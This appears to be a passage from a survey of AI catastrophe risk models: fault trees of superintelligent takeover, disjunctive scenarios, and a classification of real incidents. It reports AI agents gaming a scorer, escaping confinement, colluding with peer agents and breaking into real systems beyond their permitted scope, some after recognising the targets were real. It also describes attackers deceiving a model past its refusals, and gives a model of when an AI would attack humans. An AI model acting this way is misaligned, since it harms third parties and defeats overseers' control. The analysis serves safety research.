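Barrett and Baum model one type of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it takes off and becomes a superintelligence. It then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other lead large enough for complete world domination. The tree's top event is a global catastrophe that the superintelligence causes with this advantage. The model excludes events such as a hacked medical system or a virus that shuts down power grids, regardless of how many people they kill.

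Directly below the top event are two events that must both happen, and each of those requires three conditions.

| Event | Conditions that must all hold |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible. |
| | People create a seed AI. |
| | Containment fails. |
| The superintelligence acts unsafely. | People fail to make its goals safe. |
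| | It does not make its own goals safe. |
| | Nothing deters it. |

AND gates join these six events and conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. But nobody can change whether takeoff is possible, and Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last condition is always true and offers no protection.

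For the second half of the tree, Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of the world to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. For anyone who thinks it is, the first three conditions are enough to produce the top event, even if the AI has safe goals.

### Alternative routes and safeguards

Lower in the tree, OR gates mark events that any one of several causes could produce. People could create a seed AI by designing something new or by copying a whole human brain into a computer. A new design might have general intelligence, specialise in improving AI, or imitate only part of the brain. Copying a whole brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital description and running the result. Blocking any one of these steps would close that route but leave the others open.

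Barrett and Baum add five safeguards and draw arrows from them to the events they could influence. The arrows come from influence diagrams, which analysts use to show how decisions affect later events. An arrow means that a safeguard can change the chance of an event, though perhaps only slightly.

| Safeguard | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Each way of creating a seed AI, and projects that use no containment |
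| Enhancement of human abilities | Soft takeoffs |
| Confinement of the AI | Escape by a superintelligence |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape by a superintelligence |
| Encouragement of safety research | Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe |

A safeguard's position in a fault tree shows which scenarios it may fail to prevent. Enhanced humans might keep up with a soft takeoff, but a hard one would be too fast for them. A review board might work well against brain-like AI, which could require large dedicated projects, but badly against an AI that emerged from networks already in use. It could also miss projects that are secret or in other countries.

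The most detailed part of the tree covers human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof of safety before launch. Others, including Goertzel, preferred to train the AI during a soft takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. Barrett and Baum include both approaches and a third class for anything else. Each of the three can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the builders implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

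Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures correspond closely to the errors of theory and implementation, and Yampolskiy's saboteurs correspond to the adversary. The tree therefore contains much of what the earlier groupings listed and also shows how those items connect to other events. But its repeated "other" entries are no more informative than an "other" class in a taxonomy, and anyone calculating a total probability would have to guess a number for each.

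### What the gates do to the numbers

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have required much more research. To illustrate how the gates work with invented numbers, suppose three routes to a catastrophe each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring.

| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes must occur, and they are independent. | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
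| Any one route is enough, and they are independent. | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| Any one independent route is enough, but a shared safeguard must also fail, which it does half the time. | 0.271 × 0.5 | about 13.6% |
| The three routes always occur together, and the same safeguard must fail. | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5% |

Changing the gate from AND to OR makes the catastrophe 271 times as likely. The last two cases have the same gates, routes and safeguard, and differ only in whether the routes occur separately. An analyst cannot tell this from the shape of the tree.

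In one part of the tree, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use. They listed four kinds of safety measure that builders might put into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. The gate should be AND if one successful measure is enough to keep the AI safe, because all four would then have to fail, but OR if the AI needs all four, because any single failure would make it unsafe. They drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

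Uncertainty about which gate applies can matter more than any of the individual estimates. If each of the four measures independently had an even chance of failing, the overall failure rate would be about 6 per cent with an AND gate, where all four must fail, and about 94 per cent with an OR gate, where one failure is enough. Better estimates for each measure would be of limited use until somebody worked out how the measures combine.

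Barrett and Baum's account of containment has a similar problem, apparently by accident. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but they then restate this as requiring both failures. With invented failure rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the chance that containment fails is 60 per cent under the first version and 10 per cent under the second. The second makes more sense, because an AI that had taken off but remained contained would not have a decisive advantage.

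### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

A fault tree can also help identify where experts disagree. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, applied ASI-PATH to a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. They matched three points in the dispute to three of the six conditions.

Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values might hide them until its "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks an AI of middling intelligence would find it too hard to keep its lies consistent, so it would reveal its bad values before it learned to conceal them. Baum and colleagues call this early disclosure the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, containment is more likely to succeed.

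Bostrom stresses, on the question of whether people can give an AI safe goals, that human values are much more complex than a goal such as counting grains of sand. Goertzel, following an argument by Sotala, accepts that values are harder to learn than most concepts but notes that AI systems are getting better at learning complex things.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether an AI would correct bad goals by itself. Bostrom, like Omohundro, expects it to keep its original goals. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice. He concedes that these values might be abstract enough to allow things people would find abhorrent.

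Baum and colleagues chose a probability to represent each man's position, then weighted the two positions by how plausible they found them.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails. | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe. | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe. | 95% | 50% | 90% |

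They set the other three conditions to 100 per cent for convenience. Multiplying the figures for Bostrom gives a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe, and multiplying those for Goertzel gives 10 per cent. The weights in the table give about 25 per cent, and equal weights give about 26 per cent.

The fivefold gap between the two men's estimates is the product of three smaller gaps. Bostrom's figure is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for the goals people give an AI, and 1.9 times for the goals it gives itself. On these numbers, researchers who want to narrow the disagreement should study how well people can teach an AI human values. The treacherous turn is more famous but contributes least to the disagreement. If Baum and colleagues had given Bostrom 90 per cent of the weight on that point instead of 10, their total would have risen only from 25 to 29 per cent.

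That ranking is only as reliable as its inputs, which neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied. Baum and colleagues kept the gap on containment small because noticing bad values is only one part of containing an AI. They favoured Goertzel on this point partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people by lying. That reason is weaker now that Bengio and colleagues have described AI models practising deception in the laboratory. However, researchers caught those models, so their behaviour is closer to a sordid stumble than to a successful treacherous turn.

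Baum and colleagues averaged the two positions separately for each condition, which also assumes that learning Bostrom was right about one would reveal nothing about the others. If one of the two men were right about every condition, and each was equally likely to be the one, the correct average would be halfway between 51 and 10 per cent, or about 31 per cent instead of 26.

Baum and colleagues say that they made the estimates with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method, and that 25 per cent could be too high by several orders of magnitude. In particular, they had no justification for treating the creation of a seed AI as certain. They also warn that both experts could be wrong.

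The more durable result is that isolating an AI makes escape harder but may also deprive it of the human contact it needs to learn people's values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict isolation cuts the chance of containment failure from 50 to 30 per cent but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 40 to 70 per cent. If the two are independent, isolation slightly raises the chance of both occurring, from 20 to 21 per cent. Baum and colleagues suggest that putting a large record of human decisions inside the confined system might avoid some of this trade-off.

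### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

ASI-PATH has many alternatives in its lower layers, but they all belong to one storyline, in which an AI improves itself until it can take over the world. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) extended the approach to other storylines. A scenario is disjunctive if any of several events would be enough to cause it. A Polish magazine published the chapter in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*.

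Sotala argued that anyone who rejects one premise of the standard story, such as a hard takeoff, should check whether a catastrophe could happen without it before dismissing the whole case for AI risk. Sceptics often skipped this step, and Sotala knew of only one earlier systematic attempt at it, by Barrett and Baum.

Sotala separates the claim that an AI could become able to do great harm from the claim that its values would lead it to do so. The chapter is mainly about the first claim. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), sets out the alternatives at each step.

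| Step | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes capable enough. | One AI takes off; many AIs take off together; people gradually hand over power; an AI excels at one dangerous skill, such as cyberwarfare. |
| It becomes free to act. | It escapes; people release it for profit, on principle, for criminal ends, in desperation or because they trust it; it stays confined but people always follow its advice. |
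| It gains an advantage. | It can dominate the world; it can do catastrophic damage without dominating the world. |
| Other AIs may be involved. | There is one AI; there are several. |

The third step sets a much lower threshold than world domination. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would not have achieved world domination, but it would still have caused a catastrophe. Sotala therefore introduces a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. This does not require superintelligence, since people in charge of nuclear arsenals can already do that much damage with ordinary human abilities.

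An AI might also turn against people long before it was likely to win. Sotala uses a simple model in which a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its chance of success and U is how much it expects to value each outcome. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and continued cooperation 20. It will attack only if P is above 20 per cent. If it learns that a rival is about to take over, cooperation might be worth only 2, and a chance of just over 2 per cent would be enough. This is similar to the time pressure on Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI, but it depends on the AI's situation rather than on a stage of development.

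Combining the alternatives produces very different scenarios. In one of Sotala's examples, many weak AIs attack early, each to avoid being overtaken by another, and do enormous damage before people contain them. In another, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that never formally leaves its confinement, and the company grows steadily more powerful until it dominates the world and the AI is effectively in control. Stronger confinement would help little in the second scenario, because nobody in the company wants to keep the AI's influence out.

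### Routes that share causes

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways of presenting the risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring several conditions to hold together, while Nate Soares of MIRI treats it as something that any of several conditions could cause. The choice affects both the probability calculation and how the argument sounds, since listing many necessary conditions can make almost any event look improbable and listing many sufficient ones can make it look almost inevitable.

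The usual objection to disjunctive arguments is that people can inflate the total probability by counting more routes. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one occurs. If the ten are versions of one event and always occur together, the chance is only 10 per cent. Sotala's routes do overlap. He says in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), a forerunner of the chapter, that they are not mutually exclusive, and he notes in the chapter that faster hardware, more copies of an AI and smarter software can each help bring about the others.

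All the routes also require the AI's values to lead it to do harm, a condition that Sotala mostly leaves aside. If all AIs of a generation had the same values, and those values had a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, then adding more routes to power could not raise the total risk above 5 per cent. One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* complained that Sotala had left out many other things that must happen. This is a fair criticism of anyone who adds routes without counting the conditions each one requires.

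Sotala's basic reply still holds despite the objection, because the chance that at least one route occurs is at least as high as the chance of the most likely route. If three routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance must be between 10 and 30 per cent, however they are related. Shared causes can bring it down towards 10 per cent, but ruling out one route does not rule out the others unless they depend on the same premise.

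An analyst can also put the shared cause into the tree. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that security is weak. Each of three routes requires weak security and, if security is weak, has an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5 per cent. Treating the routes as independent would have given 27.1 per cent.

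Shared causes have the opposite effect at an AND gate. If four independent layers of protection each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all four fail together is 1 in 10,000. If the layers instead form two pairs, and both layers in a pair always fail together, the chance rises to 1 in 100. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes this point about a model of AI risk with four layers of safety. Assuming independence can therefore make a catastrophe look too likely or too unlikely, depending on the gate.

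### Later risk models

Several groups took up the idea of modelling how causes of AI risk combine. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which published a summary report in 2022, mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about advanced AI. Its members built software that could combine probability estimates for these hypotheses. The work remained far from complete, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present AI systems could become a catastrophic threat.

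By then regulators had begun to want such models. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on what they should be. Their work concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some cases in which people lose control of AI, so its subject is much closer to present systems than Barrett and Baum's was.

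Murray and colleagues (2025) start with a specific scenario and estimate how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected annual loss is $50 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8 per cent, the loss rises to $160 million, of which $110 million is due to AI. In practice, experts use AI's scores on tests of relevant skills to estimate its effect at each step, and a computer runs the calculation many times with different plausible values to produce a range.

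Jackson's own group had proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Such a network can represent shared causes that a simple fault tree leaves out, but it needs far more information. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of those causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

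The problem of shared causes remains largely unsolved. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Since an attack may need both, assuming independence would make success look less likely than it is. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and there is seldom enough data to estimate those relationships.

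Workshop participants suggested treating many results as lower bounds, because no model covers every scenario. This answers part of the complaint that risk models exaggerate, since routes nobody has thought of can only add to the total. But it is safe to call a result a lower bound only if the estimates for the included routes are not too high. If a modeller has counted overlapping routes as independent, that error raises the total while the missing routes lower it, and the two may not cancel out.

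Nobody can yet test these models on the events that matter most, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to compare them with, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. Experts have little evidence on which to base estimates and little time to make them, so some researchers have asked language models to give estimates in their place. Jackson and colleagues note that this is circular, because it uses AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems.

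They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models could disagree about the expected damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a government needs to choose between safeguards. That agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or tests, and it would not be enough to show that an AI system is safe to release.

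## Sorting real AI failures with the schemes

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, but many have failed on a smaller scale. Within a year of posting his taxonomy, Yampolskiy had listed such failures to predict what would go wrong next, and he later used more examples to revise the taxonomy. Failures since then are a harder test of the mid-2010s schemes, because some of the systems involved can carry out break-ins largely by themselves.

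### The 2016 timeline

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke. The list starts with the General Problem Solver, which failed to solve real-world problems. It also includes an early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, and a digital assistant that called its user "Ambulance" when told to "call me an ambulance".

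Yampolskiy chose the cases by three rules. Each failure had to come from the intelligence the system was supposed to display, be the first example of its kind, and not result from hacking or any other intentional cause. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see "an exponential trend" in the timeline and predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 or 2016, and none falls between 1984 and 2009. This is weak evidence of a trend, since people who suggest examples on social media probably remember recent failures better than those from the 1990s.

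A failure rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of systems in use. Suppose one AI system in 100 fails each year in a way that makes the news. If the number of systems grows from 100 to 10,000, reported failures grow from 1 to 100 a year, although each system is as reliable as before. Because of the rule about first examples, the total also depends on how finely the compiler distinguishes kinds of failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that a looser definition could extend the list almost infinitely.

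They draw a general lesson from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." This is true of any imperfect machine that stays in use long enough, and it doesn't indicate how soon the failure will come or how bad it will be. They also argue that a general AI would have all the failures of narrow AIs as well as new ones. That doesn't follow, because new abilities can remove old failures while creating others. A more general system might, for example, understand what somebody who asks for an ambulance wants.

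The timeline can't test Yampolskiy's claim that deliberately harmful AI is the worst kind, because he left deliberate harm out of it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) includes deliberate harm in a count of the 92 incidents then in a public database. Eight of them, or just under 9 per cent, involved some malicious intent. In two of the eight, the AI could count as the malicious party, and one of those was a video-game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players. The paper concludes that most AI incidents are accidents "if these examples are representative". They may not be, because people can only report incidents they notice, and competent spies and fraudsters try to hide what they do.

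### Scott and Yampolskiy's four dimensions

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) extended the earlier taxonomy for use on real cases. Scott and Yampolskiy describe each failure on four dimensions instead of placing it in one cell, and a failure can have several values on the same dimension. As examples, they code Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car.

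| Dimension | Possible values | Tay (2016) | Uber crash (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequences** | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities | Social, for a community | Physical, for an individual |
| **Agency** | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | Accidental | Negligent |
| **Preventability** | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty or impossible | With some difficulty | With some difficulty |
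| **Stage of introduction** | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | Concept or design | Testing |

Agency here means the degree of human intention. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, and intentional if it was deliberate but not malicious. The intentional category solves a problem in the matrix, where Yampolskiy had to count an AI that enforces a regime's laws as a "mistake". Scott and Yampolskiy include Chinese software that censors mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. They code it as intentional because it does what its makers want.

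The revision drops the matrix's internal column. Its agency dimension covers only human intention, so it has no category for a harmful choice by the system itself. Scott and Yampolskiy code the plot of the *Terminator* films, in which a self-aware AI tries to destroy humanity, as negligent and intentional but not malicious, though it is unclear whose intention they mean.

Scott and Yampolskiy admit that judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective, and Tay is an example. They classify its failure as accidental, which implies that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. They also trace the failure to the concept or design and think that people could have prevented it with some difficulty. But IBM's Watson had already picked up swearing from the Urban Dictionary, so another reader could fairly classify Tay's failure as negligent. The 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market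 poses a similar problem. Scott and Yampolskiy code it as partly malicious, yet it appears on the 2016 timeline, which was supposed to exclude intentional causes.

They hoped that classifying a failure would make choosing a response easier, but they do not recommend responses for each category. The extra dimensions make a case description more informative. A reader can see from the codes that the Uber crash killed or injured someone and that Tay did not. The matrix would leave out this information.

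### Five incidents in one table

The table below applies the two older schemes to Tay, the Uber crash and three incidents from 2025 and 2026. For the matrix, timing means when the system acquired its dangerous property, following Yampolskiy's rule. For agency, the coding follows Turchin and Denkenberger's advice to look for the main contributor. Other defensible choices are in brackets.

| Incident | Matrix cell | Stage | Agency |
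|---|---|---|---|
| **Tay, 2016** | c, mistake before deployment (b or h) | Current narrow AI | Human error (AI errors and bugs) |
| **Uber test car, 2018** | c, mistake before deployment (d) | Current narrow AI (robotic brains) | Human error ("rational" risk-taking; AI errors and bugs) |
| **AI-run espionage, reported in 2025** | b, on purpose after deployment | Robotic brains (current narrow AI) | Human terror (AI aligned with malevolent humans) |
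| **Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026** | c, mistake before deployment (d, g or h) | Robotic brains (hidden AI) | Many agents (non-aligned AI; human error) |
| **Breaches in misconfigured tests, disclosed in July 2026** | d, mistake after deployment (c or h) | Robotic brains (current narrow AI) | Human error (wrongly aligned AI; AI errors and bugs) |

None of the five is a global catastrophe, and Turchin and Denkenberger specifically exclude accidents with self-driving cars. Their categories can still describe whose choices caused the harm.

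The five cases chosen here cannot show which pathway is most common. They are well-known incidents, mostly hard to classify, and three are break-ins that AI companies investigated and reported themselves. Two of the organisations affected by the 2026 test breaches noticed nothing until the developer told them, so similar incidents elsewhere could easily have gone unrecorded.

### Tay and the Uber test car

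Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from other users, and within hours it was making racist remarks. Tay plausibly fits three cells of the matrix. Microsoft designed a chatbot that strangers could influence, which suggests cell c. If some of those strangers set out to make it racist, they corrupted a system after its release, as in cell b. Tay also changed through its own learning, which suggests cell h, where Yampolskiy had put Watson for much the same reason.

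Cell c is the best choice if the purpose is prevention, because Microsoft could change the design but not the behaviour of everyone on Twitter. Turchin and Denkenberger's "human error" fits for the same reason. Their "human terror" would be far too strong a label for hostile users, and they have no column for people who merely want to cause trouble.

In the Uber crash, the software wrongly dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm. Scott and Yampolskiy explain that the ride had been jerky because the car reacted to too many false alarms. A car that brakes for fewer false alarms will usually also miss more real obstacles, so reducing these reactions was a dangerous design choice and belongs in cell c.

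The car also had a safety driver, who was not watching the road. The driver's inattention did not make the software any worse, but it removed the last protection against a fault that was already there. Someone who blames the driver might choose cell d, for mistakes during use. However, the matrix classifies how a system becomes dangerous and has no obvious place for a failure of supervision. A fault tree would join the software fault and the driver's inattention with an AND gate, which shows that the crash required both.

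Turchin and Denkenberger's columns cover the driver, the software and the company, but the choice between them depends on how far back a reader traces the causes. The driver made the last human error. A reader who thinks Uber put an unready car on public roads for commercial advantage would choose "rational" risk-taking, but that choice requires evidence about the company's motives as well as the crash.

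### AI-run espionage

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a spying operation in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a released product, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

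This case is the easiest of the five to place in the matrix. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the attackers deceived it about what it was doing. Lying to a finished system was one of Yampolskiy's first examples in cell b. The main difference from his description is that the system did not have to change permanently. The same model could help an honest programmer a moment later, so "dangerous" here describes a use of the system rather than a lasting state.

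The agency columns are harder to apply. Turchin and Denkenberger associate "human terror" with hackers and states that produce AI weapons. That fits the people involved but not their aim, since spies want information. "AI aligned with malevolent humans" fits worse in one respect, because a model that its users have to trick is not aligned with them. Claude also invented some credentials and presented public information as secret, but those errors hindered the attack, so coding the incident as an AI malfunction would misstate its cause.

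### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Each of the agents' 898 tasks was to break into test software and retrieve a hidden code. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

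OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

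The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They could already work out the hidden codes, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes their concern with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

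There is a good case for cell c. During training, the model became increasingly likely to probe its surroundings for ways to cheat, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI's developers did not want that result, so it was a mistake in how they made the system. But this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's account alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and did not investigate the earlier training incidents.

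Someone who focuses on the agents' decisions would choose cell g or h. The evidence for this grew over time. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but had joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to OpenAI, some agents refused. Another hesitated over unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted its approval.

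OpenAI also made mistakes while the agents were running, which points to cell d. Staff had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to the message board, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The test also ran without the safeguards that protect released products. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that its ChatGPT customers use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons, so it is hard to treat either the model's tendencies or the missing safeguards as the sole cause.

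### Breaches in misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

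There is a strong case for human error, because the three organisations would have been safe if the test had been set up correctly. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it says the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

However, the open connection does not explain why the models behaved differently once they saw signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs, and in each it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Its package ran on 15 real systems. An internal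 research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the three models faced different tests. Still, it is hard to blame Opus 4.7's behaviour on the misconfiguration alone. Believing that a company is a dummy could excuse attacking it, but that excuse is much weaker once the model has identified the company as real. In two of the four runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, which may have been an honest mistake or motivated reasoning.

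Later evidence did not settle the matter. In September 2026, Anthropic published a further assessment covering a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats the assessment as contradicting the company's July explanation. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that more alignment training can reduce the models' biased reasoning, though Anthropic does not know exactly what causes it. If so, the models' biased reasoning contributed to the incidents, and a correctly configured test would have hidden it without removing it.

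*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, labels the breaches a malfunction due to misconfiguration. This label combines a fault in the AI with a mistake by people. That is probably more accurate than naming either alone, but neither the matrix nor Turchin and Denkenberger's table has a category for the combination.

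These incidents also show that a failure rate is hard to calculate even with good records. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the company does not say how many had a working connection. SecurityWeek reports that the first review also missed a batch of records that contained the fourth incident.

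### Timing and stage

A model being tested with a live internet connection is hard to classify as pre- or post-deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If deployment means release to customers, everything that model does is pre-deployment, including breaking into another company. If deployment means use for an intended purpose, the model was arguably already deployed, because OpenAI was using it for a test. The Uber car is hard to classify for the same reason, since it was a test vehicle on a public road.

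Yampolskiy seems to count an escape as deployment in his example of activists freeing an AI from a laboratory. On that reading, both 2026 cases move to the lower row as soon as a model reaches the internet. But the row then shows where the harm happened rather than when the system became dangerous.

The division can also give a false sense of safety by suggesting that a system is less dangerous before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, so their tests combined strong abilities with weaker protection than customers would have had. Recording what a system could access and which safeguards were running would be more useful for preventing similar incidents. Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security standards as any other system that runs its models.

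A different weakness of Turchin and Denkenberger's stages is that all five incidents fit in the two narrow-AI rows, even though a chatbot that repeats abuse and a group of agents that breaks into a company's servers are very different threats. "Robotic brains" is the closest match for the recent models but still a poor one, because they have much more than "some" command of language and were not controlling robots.

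The agents at Hugging Face also did things that the scheme lists only for a later, self-improving AI. They escaped confinement and worked on the internet for days before OpenAI understood what was happening, which resembles the "hidden AI" stage. But they were not improving their own design or preparing to take over the world, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some dangers of the later stages can evidently appear early and without the others.

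### Cause and agency

The matrix works best when one party clearly corrupts a system, as in the espionage campaign. It works badly when a human mistake gives a system an opportunity and the outcome also depends on how the system behaves, as in the misconfigured tests. Recording those tests only in cell d would direct attention to network settings, and recording them only in cell h would direct it to the models, although Anthropic had reason to work on both.

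Sorting by agency has one important advantage. Turchin and Denkenberger's columns separate the two sets of 2026 breaches, which the matrix could put in the same cells. According to The National CIO Review, each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance of Claude, with no coordination between agents. Coordination was central at Hugging Face, where OpenAI describes agents dividing up the work, sharing discoveries and taking on each other's goals. The "many agents" column describes this better than any cell of the matrix. Yampolskiy's example in cell h, of AIs that are dangerous only in combination, is not a close match because some of these agents were already trying to cheat before they found the others.

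Even so, the column fits the number of agents better than the way they interacted. Turchin and Denkenberger mainly had arms races and similar traps in mind, but the agents at Hugging Face did not always put their own interests first. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

The difference affects the remedy, because an arms race calls for rules that bind every competitor, but here one company ran all the agents. OpenAI could act alone, and it says it is now isolating the agents more strictly and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

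## Later classifications that asked the same questions

The largest reuse of Yampolskiy's matrix came in August 2024, almost nine years after he posted it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Queensland and elsewhere released the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that other people had described. They sorted entries from the database with the matrix and revised the matrix wherever entries did not fit. By then, other researchers had begun to ask whether classifying causes as either malice or mistake leaves out an important kind.

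### A database of published risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, explain that people who write about AI often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or that a government should not spy on people. To make descriptions of risk comparable, Slattery and colleagues collected published classifications of AI risk and copied the risks each one listed.

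Their searches found 17,288 records. Software that learned from their early choices put the most promising records first, and they stopped after screening 7,945. This produced 43 suitable documents, and later recommendations added 31. The first version of the database had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The 2026 paper in the journal *Patterns* covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

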